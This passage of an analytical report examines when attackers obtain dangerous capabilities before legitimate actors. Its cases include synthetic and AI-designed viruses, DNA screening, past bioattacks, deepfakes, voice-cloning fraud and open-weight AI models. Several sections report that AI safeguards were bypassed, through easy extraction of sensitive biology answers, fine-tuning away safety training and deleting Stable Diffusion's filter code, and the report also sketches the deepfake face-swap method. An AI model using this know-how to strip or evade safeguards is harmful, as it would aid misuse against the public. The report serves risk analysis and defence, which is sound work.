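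Horsepox doesn't infect humans, but Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, acknowledge that any method for assembling it would also work for smallpox. They argue that they gave little away, because talented scientists could already find what they needed in published work and everyone else would lack the advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, agreed that the horsepox synthesis paper didn't greatly change the chance of someone recreating smallpox. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, thought it made the task technically easier and that the benefits didn't justify this. Koblentz also doubted the benefits, finding the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker.

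Much of this disagreement is about who the attacker would be. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* notes that the technical demands would rule out several types of malicious actor. It also notes that after scientists built a bacterium's much larger genome in 2010, nobody seriously doubted that they could build any virus. A hostile state's virologists therefore learned little from the horsepox paper, and a terrorist cell without virologists couldn't have used it. The people it might have helped are in between, such as a trained biologist who was unsure whether the project was feasible.

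The scientists gave the authorities advance notice. They told the World Health Organization about their interest in the project, and four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at the scientists' request. The paper came out in January 2018, more than ten months after the company's announcement.

Money probably isn't what has kept attackers from copying the work. Noyce and Evans report that the cost of synthesising genes fell about 250-fold in ten years, or 1.74-fold a year. If the cost of the whole project had fallen at that rate, the earlier formula gives the wait for someone with $10,000 as

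t = ln(100,000/10,000) / ln(1.74) ≈ 4.2 years

so that person could have paid for it in 2021. The true wait is longer, because skilled labour and laboratory space haven't become cheaper at anything like that rate. But a crime syndicate with RAND's $1 million could have afforded the project on the day Tonix announced it.

### Viruses designed by AI

In September 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, posted a paper on the first working viral genomes designed by AI. The viruses infect only bacteria. According to Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, the AI models proposed nearly 300 viruses, and 16 worked. Some could kill bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus the team used as a template. This might eventually help doctors treat infections that antibiotics can't.

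The team had deliberately left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Inglesby and a colleague at Johns Hopkins, Moritz Hanke, warned in *Science* that someone could partly undo this precaution by training the models further on dangerous viruses. They said it was unclear how easy this would be or how well it would work. Pappas points out in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that the precaution was also largely voluntary and that the model is open-source.

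The 16 viruses are more than 90% similar to existing ones, though some of the alarm about them comes from the word "new". In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026), a blogger with a background in studying such viruses, compares the experiment to training a language model on many copies of a famous poem, giving it the opening line and then congratulating it on writing poetry. If the comparison is fair, the experiment is evidence that AI can vary a well-studied virus, but only weak evidence that it can invent one. The blogger would still like the researchers to stop.

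Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that the first signs of AI designing viruses might appear a year or six months before AI can fully do so, and that researchers don't have a good sense of which. She also said American lawmakers seem to be waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they act.

### Twenty-four years of checking DNA orders

The obvious defence against misuse of mail-order DNA is for the companies that sell it to check what customers order and who they are. Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first to do so, agreed to test screening software after the 2001 anthrax attacks.

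The response to the poliovirus paper was slow. In 2004, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed screening every DNA order, and Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a sentence of 25 years to life. In June 2006, a reporter from *The Guardian* invented a company and had a small, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. Seven DNA companies formed a consortium that summer, partly to prevent badly designed regulation, but the consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

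The US government published voluntary guidance on screening in 2010, eight years after the poliovirus paper. In 2023, an executive order made screening a condition of federal research funding. Another order reversed that requirement in 2025. As of June 2026, Epstein and colleagues considered the way forward uncertain.

Screening DNA orders is difficult partly because scientists haven't agreed on which sequences are dangerous. The falling price of DNA also makes the technology harder to guard, as well as more accessible. When screening software flags an order, an expert may have to work out whether it's a false alarm, and the sale may barely cover the expert's time.

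A later warning got a much faster response. Researchers at Microsoft used AI to redesign toxic proteins on a computer, and found that screening software didn't recognise many of the results. Before publishing the work in *Science* in October 2025, they told the software's maintainers, who quickly released patches. Pappas writes that the patches reduced the vulnerability.

The researchers didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. Under this report's rule for dating cases, they hadn't demonstrated a weapon, but they had demonstrated a vulnerability in software that companies were using. The maintainers could fix it without knowing whether any of the toxins worked. The fix was also easier because only a handful of organisations had to act, and none of them needed a new law. The poliovirus paper, by contrast, gave Congress, regulators and an industry a general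 reason to worry, and they still had to agree on what to do.

### Poisoned salad and harmless anthrax

The people who have carried out biological attacks used older methods than synthetic biology. In 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, with salmonella. They made 751 people ill, but nobody died. They were testing a way to keep voters at home during a county election. The group had money, a medical clinic and a nurse to run the project, and it used bacteria that many laboratories keep.

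Health officials investigated the outbreak and suspected that restaurant workers had handled the food badly. It was actually the largest biological attack in American history, which came to light about a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused his own aides. If he had not fallen out with them, officials might still attribute the outbreak to poor hygiene.

In 1993, Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that later killed people with nerve agents, sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building it owned in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody seems to have fallen ill. Tests published in 2001 matched the bacteria to a strain used in animal vaccines, which is practically harmless to people. The sect also struggled with contaminated equipment and with spreading what it produced. Its failures are good evidence that biological weapons were difficult for a rich group of amateurs in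 the 1990s, but this is only one group, and some of its mistakes were basic ones that a competent microbiologist would have caught.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Unlike Aum's anthrax, this was a dangerous strain in a form that people could easily inhale.

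The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, who had spent decades working on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The FBI closed the case in 2010.

The evidence against Ivins is disputed. Investigators relied partly on genetic tests linking the spores to a flask in his care. In 2011, a National Research Council panel found that the tests were consistent with this link, but that the science alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. The FBI replied that it had never relied on the science alone, and pointed to Ivins's late nights in the laboratory and his behaviour during the investigation. Some of his colleagues didn't believe he could have made the powder there unnoticed. The FBI had also wrongly pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill,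 for years, and the government later paid him a settlement.

If the FBI was right, the usual argument about who comes first does not hold here, even though a lawful programme had the capability before any low-resource attacker. The attacker came from that programme, which also supplied his bacteria, equipment and training, so he didn't need to copy anything or wait for costs to fall. Under this report's definitions, he was part of a legitimate actor until he prepared the letters and a low-resource attacker from then on, a change that monitoring scientific progress would not have revealed.

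After the 2001 anthrax attacks, the US government spent far more on biodefence, so more people learned to handle dangerous pathogens. Nearly all of them are presumably trustworthy, but expanding research to stay ahead of attackers also increases the number of people with the skills to carry out an attack.

If the FBI was wrong, the spores may have come from a different insider, which would leave the argument much the same. If an outsider made them, that would be worse, because someone without a government laboratory would have succeeded where Aum, despite its money, had failed.

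### What the absence of an attack can tell us

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no confirmed case of a low-resource attacker using synthetic biology to do harm, or having a weapon ready that was made with it. The lags between legitimate and malicious actors are therefore known only as minimums.

| Capability | Legitimate actor's demonstration | Lag so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building poliovirus from its sequence | July 2002 | At least 24 years |
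| Reconstructing the 1918 flu virus | October 2005 | At least 21 years |
| Building a poxvirus | March 2017 or earlier | At least 9 years |
| Designing a working viral genome with AI | September 2025 | At least 14 months |

It's tempting to read the first row as proof that the danger is remote. A simple calculation shows how little it proves. Suppose that attacks with synthetic viruses happen at random, at an average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is then

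P(none) = e^(−rT)

This probability falls to 5% when rT is about 3. If T is 24.4 years, r is then about 0.12 attacks a year, so the record is good evidence against a rate higher than one attack every eight years. It's compatible with any lower rate, including one attack every ten years, which would be a catastrophe with a contagious virus. For viruses designed by AI, T is little more than a year, so the record can't rule out two attacks a year.

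The calculation also assumes that the rate is constant, which is probably too optimistic. DNA is far cheaper than it was in 2002 and many more people know how to work with it, so most of those 24 years were harder for an attacker than the next 24 will be. Decades without an attack can also end abruptly, as they did with nerve agents.

There could be several reasons why no attacks are known, and they differ in what they imply about how long the lag will last. Perhaps nobody capable of making a virus has wanted to, in which case a group could end the lag by recruiting one such person. Perhaps some groups have tried and failed for lack of skill, in which case the lag depends on how long the skill stays rare. Screening may have deterred some groups. An attack may also have gone unrecognised, as the Rajneeshees' did for a year.

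### Does AI help beginners in the laboratory?

Skill is the only one of these barriers that AI might remove. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to the research group METR (2026). But someone who gets good advice about a failed experiment may still be unable to carry out the next one.

There is good evidence that AI helps beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also did better than experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that experts had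 attempted. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

The study has some weaknesses. Ten people without a scientific background did all the written and multiple-choice problems, the participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions online. The AI models also often scored higher alone than the novices did with AI help, so people were sometimes making the answers worse.

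The best test of AI's effect on laboratory work is a trial by Active Site, an American non-profit. Earlier trials had ten participants or fewer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that represent the stages of building a virus. The end product was harmless. Nobody taught them anything except safety and, before the trial, how to use AI. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

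Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists beforehand. The respondents forecast much higher rates of 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group.

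The result doesn't rule out a benefit from AI, because with so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with a slight hindrance or a substantial benefit, but probably not with a gain close to the fourfold one on computer problems.

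Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

The trial's design makes it hard to say what the results mean for a real attacker. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project. Both made the trial easier than a real attack. But participants could work only four hours a day, couldn't ask anyone for help and had no particular reason to persist after the eight weeks, whereas a determined group could take two years. The models were also missing some of their usual safeguards, which made them more helpful than the versions on sale. They included Claude Opus 4, whose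 release Adler had called a warning sign weeks before the trial began.

A reanalysis by researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND suggests that many people were only partly right to take the result as confirmation that hands-on skill is the real barrier. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI models. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made the laboratory work look like the main obstacle. But many had also requested wrong materials, and then used those. Only 29 people began their final attempt with a combination that could have worked, and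 the success rate among them was 41%.

The higher figure may overstate the participants' ability, because people who noticed the AI's mistakes were perhaps also better with their hands. Still, the AI models often gave bad advice on a problem that requires no manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The trial is therefore a decent measure of how much AI could help beginners in the summer of 2025, but it probably underestimates how much AI can help them now. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with the newer models.

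There also seems to be no published laboratory trial of how much AI helps people who already have some training. A trained biologist would often notice when an AI model is wrong and know what to ask next, while a beginner may not. Trained people also need less help to become dangerous, and if the FBI is right, an expert carried out the deadliest biological attack described in this section.

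## Conditions under which attackers come first

Legitimate actors still lead in building viruses. But the Islamic State made consumer drones a routine weapon before any army did, and terrorists adopted the explosive TATP after armies and companies had rejected it. The model from Pilz and colleagues can't explain either case, because it assumes that every actor must reach the same performance threshold to gain a given capability. Attackers and legitimate users often need different things from the same technology, so a version that is useless to one may be good enough for the other.

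### Unequal standards

Suppose a legitimate user needs a version that costs C_L to develop and will spend B_L on it. An attacker can manage with a version that costs C_A and will spend B_A. If both costs fall by a factor of k each year, they have to wait

t_L = ln(C_L/B_L) / ln(k)

t_A = ln(C_A/B_A) / ln(k)

and the attacker comes first when

C_A/B_A < C_L/B_L

Suppose a company needs a $1 billion system and has $100 million to spend, while a gang needs a crude $2 million version and has $1 million. If costs fall to a third each year, the company waits about 2.1 years and the gang about 0.6, so the gang finishes first, with a lag of roughly −1.5 years. This happens because the gang has a hundredth of the company's money but its version costs a five-hundredth as much. If the crude version cost $10 million, they would finish at the same time.

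The company could, however, have paid for the $2 million version on the first day. It comes second only if it has no use for a crude version and nobody there builds one out of curiosity. The inequality therefore predicts which actor will first have a version worth using. That may not be the actor who first gets any version to work.

B_L is the amount the legitimate user is willing to spend, which may be far less than it has. If no lawful organisation wants the capability, B_L is zero and no legitimate user ever acquires it. If both sides can already afford their versions, the order depends on who tries first and who needs permission.

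The two costs may also fall at different rates. If most of the company's $1 billion goes on safety testing and skilled labour, its costs might fall only 1.5-fold a year. The company would then wait 5.7 years, and the gang would lead by about five years.

### Attackers who can live with failure

An attacker's version is often cheaper because it doesn't have to work very well. *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (Fishman, 2026) considers weapons that choose their own targets. They may hit the wrong target, waste an expensive system, or cause political and moral fallout, and Fishman expects these problems to restrain states more than terrorists. A drone running a free vision model might be too inaccurate for most armies but good enough for a group willing to attack civilians. Fishman co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers and acknowledges a commercial interest in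 the subject.

This seems to conflict with the evidence that terrorists are conservative about new weapons. The explanation is probably that attackers tolerate errors that hurt other people much more readily than errors that hurt themselves. A dud bomb endangers the group, while a drone that hits a bystander does the group very little harm.

Fraud is the extreme case because it can be profitable even when almost every attempt fails. If an automated phone call costs $1 and persuades one person in 200 to hand over $2,000, the fraudster spends an average of $200 per success and keeps $1,800. A bank would shut down an automated phone line that failed 199 of every 200 callers, so fraudsters can use the technology before it is reliable enough for banks.

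An analyst can recognise this condition in advance by estimating how often the harmful use must succeed to be worthwhile, and by asking who would suffer from the failures. Prototypes that companies have shelved as too unreliable are worth re-examining.

### No lawful buyer, and parts from a shop

Attackers can also lead when legitimate users don't want the capability, as with the explosive TATP. An analyst can try to predict such cases by identifying the finished harmful product and asking whether any lawful customer would pay for it. If none would, the first sign of the capability will probably come from people who want to misuse it, perhaps in an online forum.

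If the parts are already cheap, as they were for the Islamic State's drones, attackers don't need to wait for prices to fall. A government can fairly easily check in advance what attackers could build by giving a few testers a consumer's budget and a month. A hobbyist's video of a crude version is also a warning, even if professionals find it laughable.

### Deepfakes

Deepfakes, fake images, videos or recordings made with AI, met several of these conditions. Film studios could already change faces, but it took skilled artists a lot of work. In December 2016, the *Star Wars* film *Rogue One* included a digital recreation of Peter Cushing, who had died in 1994.

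Researchers had been automating face swapping for years. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020) dates the first more automated systems to between 2004 and 2008. In late 2016, Iryna Korshunova and colleagues published a method for swapping faces in photographs with neural networks. It needed a separate network for each face, and *One Shot Face Swapping on Megapixels* (2021) mentions one for Nicolas Cage and another for Taylor Swift.

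*The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) reports that on 2 November 2017 an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" opened a forum for putting female celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. The user had built the face-swapping program with open-source software.

The program had an encoder, En, which compressed a picture of a face into a short code, and two decoders, which turned the code back into a picture. One decoder, De_s, learned to rebuild the face of the celebrity. The other, De_t, learned to rebuild the face of the performer in the original video. For a picture x_s of the celebrity and a picture x_t of the performer, training aimed for

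De_s(En(x_s)) = x_s

De_t(En(x_t)) = x_t

Because both people shared one encoder, the code came to describe things that any face has, such as its expression and angle, while each decoder learned what one person looked like. To make the fake, the program encoded the performer's face and used the celebrity's decoder:

fake = De_s(En(x_t))

This gave the celebrity's face the performer's expression. The program repeated the step for every frame of the video.

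In January 2018, another Reddit user posted FakeApp, which made the method much easier to use, according to DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn*. Reddit removed the forum on 7 February, 97 days after it opened, but this was too late to stop the method from spreading. The creator's code went to the open-source community, where other programmers improved it.

Ajder and colleagues, who worked for a company that sold deepfake detection, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, almost twice as many as in December 2018. Of these, 96% were pornographic, and all the pornographic ones they analysed showed women. The four largest websites devoted to deepfake pornography had received more than 134 million views. The true number was probably higher, because the count covered only the English-speaking internet.

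The same study describes DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. It launched on 23 June 2019, and its website went offline less than 24 hours after a critical article appeared on 27 June. The creators said they would release no more versions, but other people repackaged the software and kept distributing it. Two new websites sold a version advertised as improved for as little as $1 a photo.

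Legitimate uses took longer to develop. In December 2020, MIT Technology Review's *The year deepfakes went mainstream* reported that the vast majority of deepfakes were still fake pornography. That year, Disney published a method that *Procedural animations in interactive art experiences* (2021) calls the first to produce convincing face swaps at 1024 by 1024 pixels. In *DeepFaceLab*, Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020) also reported cinema-quality results from their free tool, the most popular one for making deepfakes. Seven of the paper's 11 authors were freelancers.

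Studios then began to hire the hobbyists. In July 2021, The Independent reported that Lucasfilm's effects division had recruited Shamook, a YouTuber who had spent four days improving the young Luke Skywalker in *The Mandalorian*. Chris Umé, who co-authored DeepFaceLab, co-founded Metaphysic, a company whose software made Tom Hanks look younger in the 2024 film *Here*.

Academics had neural face swapping about a year before the Reddit user, at least for photographs. But the user seems to have been the first to make a practical tool for video, and its first mass use was sexual abuse. That abuse came about two and a half years before Disney's method for face swaps good enough for a cinema, although the two products weren't of the same quality. A journalist at 404 Media remembers the first deepfake they saw, in 2017, as a short animated clip that was shockingly realistic for the time. A studio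 would have needed something that looked convincing on a large screen, as well as the actor's consent.

Someone tracking research might have been watching the wrong technique. Papers mentioning generative adversarial networks, then the most popular way to make synthetic images, rose from 74 in 2016 to 469 in 2017, but the Reddit user's original program didn't use these networks.

### Voice-cloning fraud

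Legitimate companies reached voice cloning before criminals did. In November 2016, Adobe demonstrated a prototype that could make a recorded speaker appear to say new words. About 28 months later, in March 2019, criminals reportedly imitated the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded the head of a British subsidiary to transfer €220,000. Fortune (2019) reported that the victim's insurer, Euler Hermes, made the story public to raise awareness. The claim that the criminals used AI rests largely on the insurer's account.

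Companies developed synthetic voices before criminals used them, probably because they wanted them for lawful products such as audiobooks and navigation systems. Criminals could then use the technology in scam calls with little adaptation, since a poor phone line hides flaws and a frightened parent may not listen closely. By 2019, Ajder and colleagues had found someone selling custom voice clones for $10 per 50 words.

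Criminals have since attempted more ambitious frauds. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million in 15 transactions after joining a video call on which every colleague was a deepfake, according to Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026). In 2025, the FBI warned that criminals were cloning the voices of senior American officials. In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, Arshad (2026) reports an expert's advice that every family should agree on a safe word.

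The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the best recent US figures. In 2025 the bureau received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Businesses lost just over $30 million to AI-assisted scams in which criminals pose as executives or suppliers, about 1% of their total losses to that type of scam.

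These figures are probably too low, because many victims don't realise that a scammer used AI. Some errors will go the other way, since victims can also mistake a good human impressionist for a cloned voice. For comparison, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, recorded more than $3.5 billion in losses to impostor scams in 2025, without separating those that involved AI. The losses from cloned voices are serious, but they seem to be a small share of identified fraud.

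### Laws, contracts and purchasing rules

A legitimate user who can afford a capability may still have to wait for permission. Suppose a hospital and a gang can both pay for a new tool today. If the hospital needs two years to get approval and the gang needs three months to prepare, the gang will use it 21 months earlier. Deepfake makers who ignored the need for consent had a similar advantage over film studios.

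Rules that require regulatory approval before sale usually delay a product's use but not its demonstration. A company can often demonstrate a product in its laboratory years before a regulator lets anyone buy it, so attackers may be the first to use a capability in public without being the first to have it.

It's also easy to exaggerate how quickly attackers adapt. Fishman says that terrorists adopt technology faster than large government bureaucracies, but recalls that in 2007 al-Qaeda still preferred old-fashioned web forums to social media, and took about three more years to switch in earnest. Broekaert and Clarke criticise the common view that militants nearly always outpace slow security services. An analyst can compare how long a particular approval takes with how long a particular attack would take to prepare. Regulators and armies often publish how long their approvals take.

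### Theft and insiders

Theft can't make the lag negative, because someone must build a capability before attackers can steal it. But it can put attackers ahead of every legitimate actor except the one they stole from. The people who needed protection from the Coruna kit learned about it only after criminals had begun using it.

When an attacker steals a capability, C_A in the inequality is the cost of the theft, not of development. If a model costs $1 billion to train and an employee can be bribed for $200,000, a gang with $1 million can have the model on the first day. An insider, like the suspected sender of the anthrax letters, already has access and doesn't need to bribe anyone.

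Warning signs include a large number of people who can copy the capability, a copy that works without its builders' help, and an owner who would not notice the loss.

### Capabilities found after release

AI developers can also release capabilities they don't know about. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, warn that tests before release won't catch everything, because people can use a general-purpose model in ways that are hard to foresee.

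An attacker can also add a capability after release that the developer may never have had. Anyone with an open-weight model can fine-tune it (train it further on examples of their choice) and remove its safeguards. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022, could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. The developer removed sexual images from the training data for version 2.0 but couldn't recall the copies of earlier versions that people had already downloaded.

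OpenAI tried to anticipate how attackers might modify its gpt-oss models before it released them in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous assessment should include the ways malicious users could feasibly modify a model. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and at hacking challenges. The modified model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and the researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little risk.

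The researchers admitted that a real attacker might get more out of the model. Their training sets were limited, and someone could add back dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of their tests were also harmless substitutes for the real tasks.

According to the paper, another problem with judging each release by how much risk it adds is that small increases accumulate. If every new open-weight model were 5% more capable than the last, each developer could fairly say its release made little difference, but capability would rise by 63% over ten releases.

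Safety training alone is a weak defence once the weights are public. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) cite earlier findings that fine-tuning often only hides a capability, so a little more training can restore it. They tried removing text about dangerous biology from the training data before training began. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models with ordinary safeguards could. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and an attacker could supply it with a search tool.

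The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that attackers may also be able to find flaws in closed models by studying similar open-weight models, since the developer's monitoring would make it harder to search the closed models directly.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns that people might discover a model is dangerous only after someone has misused it. The risk is highest when a developer publishes the weights, tests only the unmodified version, and doesn't retest it when better ways of using models appear.

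### Does the order hold for catastrophes?

None of these capabilities has killed thousands of people, so someone who believes that legitimate actors usually lead could reply that attackers have come first only with fairly low-harm ones. But TATP has killed dozens of people, and deepfake pornography seriously harms the women in it.

The conditions help explain why. A fraudster with a cloned voice needs little more than a phone, but someone with an AI-designed poison still has to produce and distribute it, so C_A stays high. Tolerance of failure also helps less with poisons, because failed attempts are slow and risky. Legitimate actors also have reasons to work on dangerous pathogens, such as developing vaccines, so B_L isn't zero.

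The historical record also favours well-resourced institutions, but it is short. They were the first to build nuclear weapons, nerve agents, synthetic poliovirus, the reconstructed 1918 flu virus and a synthetic poxvirus. If such institutions came first only 55% of the time, there would still be a 5% chance of them coming first in all five cases. That calculation assumes the cases are independent, which they aren't, so the evidence is weaker than the 5% figure implies.

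Attackers may also settle for less than a catastrophe. Fishman suggests that terrorists could use biology to disrupt society by attacking farming instead of people, which would be easier and less dangerous for them. CSIS expects AI to reinforce existing trends in terrorism, such as attacks by people acting alone, more than to create new forms. Defenders who prepare only for the worst capabilities would miss harms like these.

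Theft, insiders and released models are the most serious exceptions to the reply, because they don't force the attacker to settle for a cruder weapon. Legitimate actors will probably still build most catastrophic capabilities first, but an attacker who gets one from them could be only days behind.

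## When being first gives a usable warning

A lead of several years is useless to defenders who hear about it late or need even longer to react. What they need is spare time, the part of the lag that remains after both delays:

S = L − V − R

L is the lag, V is the delay before responders learn of the first demonstration, and R is how long they take to respond. If S is negative, attackers can use the capability for a period of |S| before the defences are ready.

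Suppose an AI developer discovers in January that its model can take over the control software in many waterworks. It tells the waterworks in April, and they need eight months to replace the software. Criminals make the first attack the following January. The lag is 12 months, so

S = 12 − 3 − 8 = 1 month

If the developer had waited until June to tell anyone, S would have been −1, and the criminals would have had a month to attack waterworks that were still vulnerable.

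Nine months' warning can be enough for one waterworks but not for another. A large one with its own engineers might protect itself in three months, with six to spare. A small one that has to wait for a contractor might need 20 months, which would leave it exposed for 11.

Nobody knows the lag in advance, so the waterworks can't do this subtraction in April. Suppose they believe that the first attack is equally likely to come at any moment, with an average wait of m months after the announcement. The chance that they finish first is

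P(in time) = e^(−R/m)

With an average wait of nine months and a response that takes eight, legitimate actors have a month to spare on average but only a 41% chance of finishing the response in time. Halving the response time would raise that chance to 64%.

### How much time open-weight models leave

For AI, the lag can be treated as ending when an equally capable open-weight model is released, because the original developer can't refuse requests to that model or close its users' accounts. Most estimates of the gap are a few months. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average in general ability. Adler's comparison of o1 with DeepSeek's model gives four months, and AISI's July 2026 estimate for hacking was four to seven months.

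The gap is harder to date in biology. When Anthropic tested DeepSeek's model in early 2025, it found few if any guardrails against answering sensitive questions about biological weapons, but the model wasn't yet very capable in that area. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss that August, and even a version its researchers had deliberately made dangerous did worse than o3, which had been on sale since April. gpt-oss was therefore at least three and a half months behind o3, though another open-weight model might have been closer.

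If the gap is four to seven months and everyone hears about the capability on the day the frontier model comes out, a company that takes two months to install a patch has two to five months to spare. A health service that needs three years to build a system for detecting new diseases is 29 to 32 months short. Even if the gap doubled, the health service would still be at least 22 months short.

Some attackers will take longer than the gap suggests, because the largest open-weight models need expensive computers. Toner says it often takes a couple of years before a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a high-end gaming chip. Other attackers will be faster, because they can misuse the closed model itself.

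Developers can give defenders more time by telling them about dangerous capabilities before releasing a model. If a developer finds one three months before release, telling defenders immediately gives them seven to ten months instead of four to seven. Anthropic did something like this when it gave defenders access to Mythos but kept it from the public.

### How late testers notice

A developer can't disclose a capability that its tests have missed. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* models this delay by placing all dangerous capabilities on a single scale, y, from mild to severe. An AI model's true level at time t is y_t. Testers run a set of tests and report the highest level they saw it reach, ŷ. The function r(y) is the sensitivity of the tests at each level. If the true level has passed some threshold y*, the chance that the tests miss this is

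P(ŷ < y*) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, so that r is a constant k, the chance of noticing is

P(noticed) = 1 − e^(−k(y_t − y*))

When an AI model first crosses the threshold, y_t equals y* and this chance is zero. The chance rises only as models move further past it. The paper assumes that a model always fails tests for dangers beyond its ability, so testers can underestimate the danger but never overestimate it.

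Suppose the danger level rises by one unit a month and k is 0.3. The chance of noticing is then 26% one month after the crossing, 50% after 2.3 months, and 59% after three months. If the tests were half as sensitive, reaching 50% would take 4.6 months. The open-weight gap is four to seven months, so a delay of 2.3 months leaves between 1.7 and 4.7 months, and a delay of 4.6 months might leave none.

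Gaps in the tests can be worse than low sensitivity. If no test covers the first four units above the threshold, nobody can notice the crossing for four months, even if the tests for more severe dangers are excellent. The paper therefore recommends balancing investment between tests close to the current estimated level and tests for more severe dangers.

These values of k are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. The single scale is also a simplification, since an AI could be excellent at hacking and poor at biology. Still, the model explains why "our tests found nothing" is weak evidence soon after a large jump in ability, when a dangerous AI may be only slightly past the threshold.

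### A developer's alarm as a leading indicator

When Adler wrote about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, testing for dangerous capabilities was voluntary for American developers, and some had released leading models without publishing safety tests alongside them. A company that delayed a release to test more carefully risked losing ground to a less cautious competitor. Adler proposed a legal duty to test, perhaps with a minimum testing period. Such a period could help defenders by giving developers time to find dangerous capabilities and by delaying attackers' access to the model.

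Anthropic published unusually detailed test results for Claude Opus 4. Some of its tests checked whether the model could help someone with a basic scientific education write a complete plan for making a biological weapon, and others whether it could answer sensitive questions as an expert would. Anthropic announced that it could no longer rule out significant help from the model. Adler inferred that other developers would soon have similar models, since Anthropic had no secret technique and the leading companies usually matched one another within months. Some of those developers would take fewer precautions, and some would be outside American jurisdiction.

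Because "we can't rule it out" is a weaker claim than "it works", a developer can say it before anyone has demonstrated the capability, so V can be negative. If a developer gives this warning six months before the first demonstration and the lag is another six months, defenders have a year.

The drawback is more false alarms, and it's still unclear whether this was one. Active Site's laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit for novices, but newer models might help them more. Toner argued that the warning was already clear enough for society to start working on defences. She pointed to OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

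### What silence tells a forecaster

Forecasters also have to interpret the absence of a warning. If no legitimate actor has demonstrated a capability, whether attackers are unlikely to have it depends on how reliably legitimate actors come first.

Let A mean that attackers have the capability and N mean that no legitimate actor has demonstrated it. Bayes' rule gives

P(A | N) = P(N | A) P(A) / [P(N | A) P(A) + P(N | not A) P(not A)]

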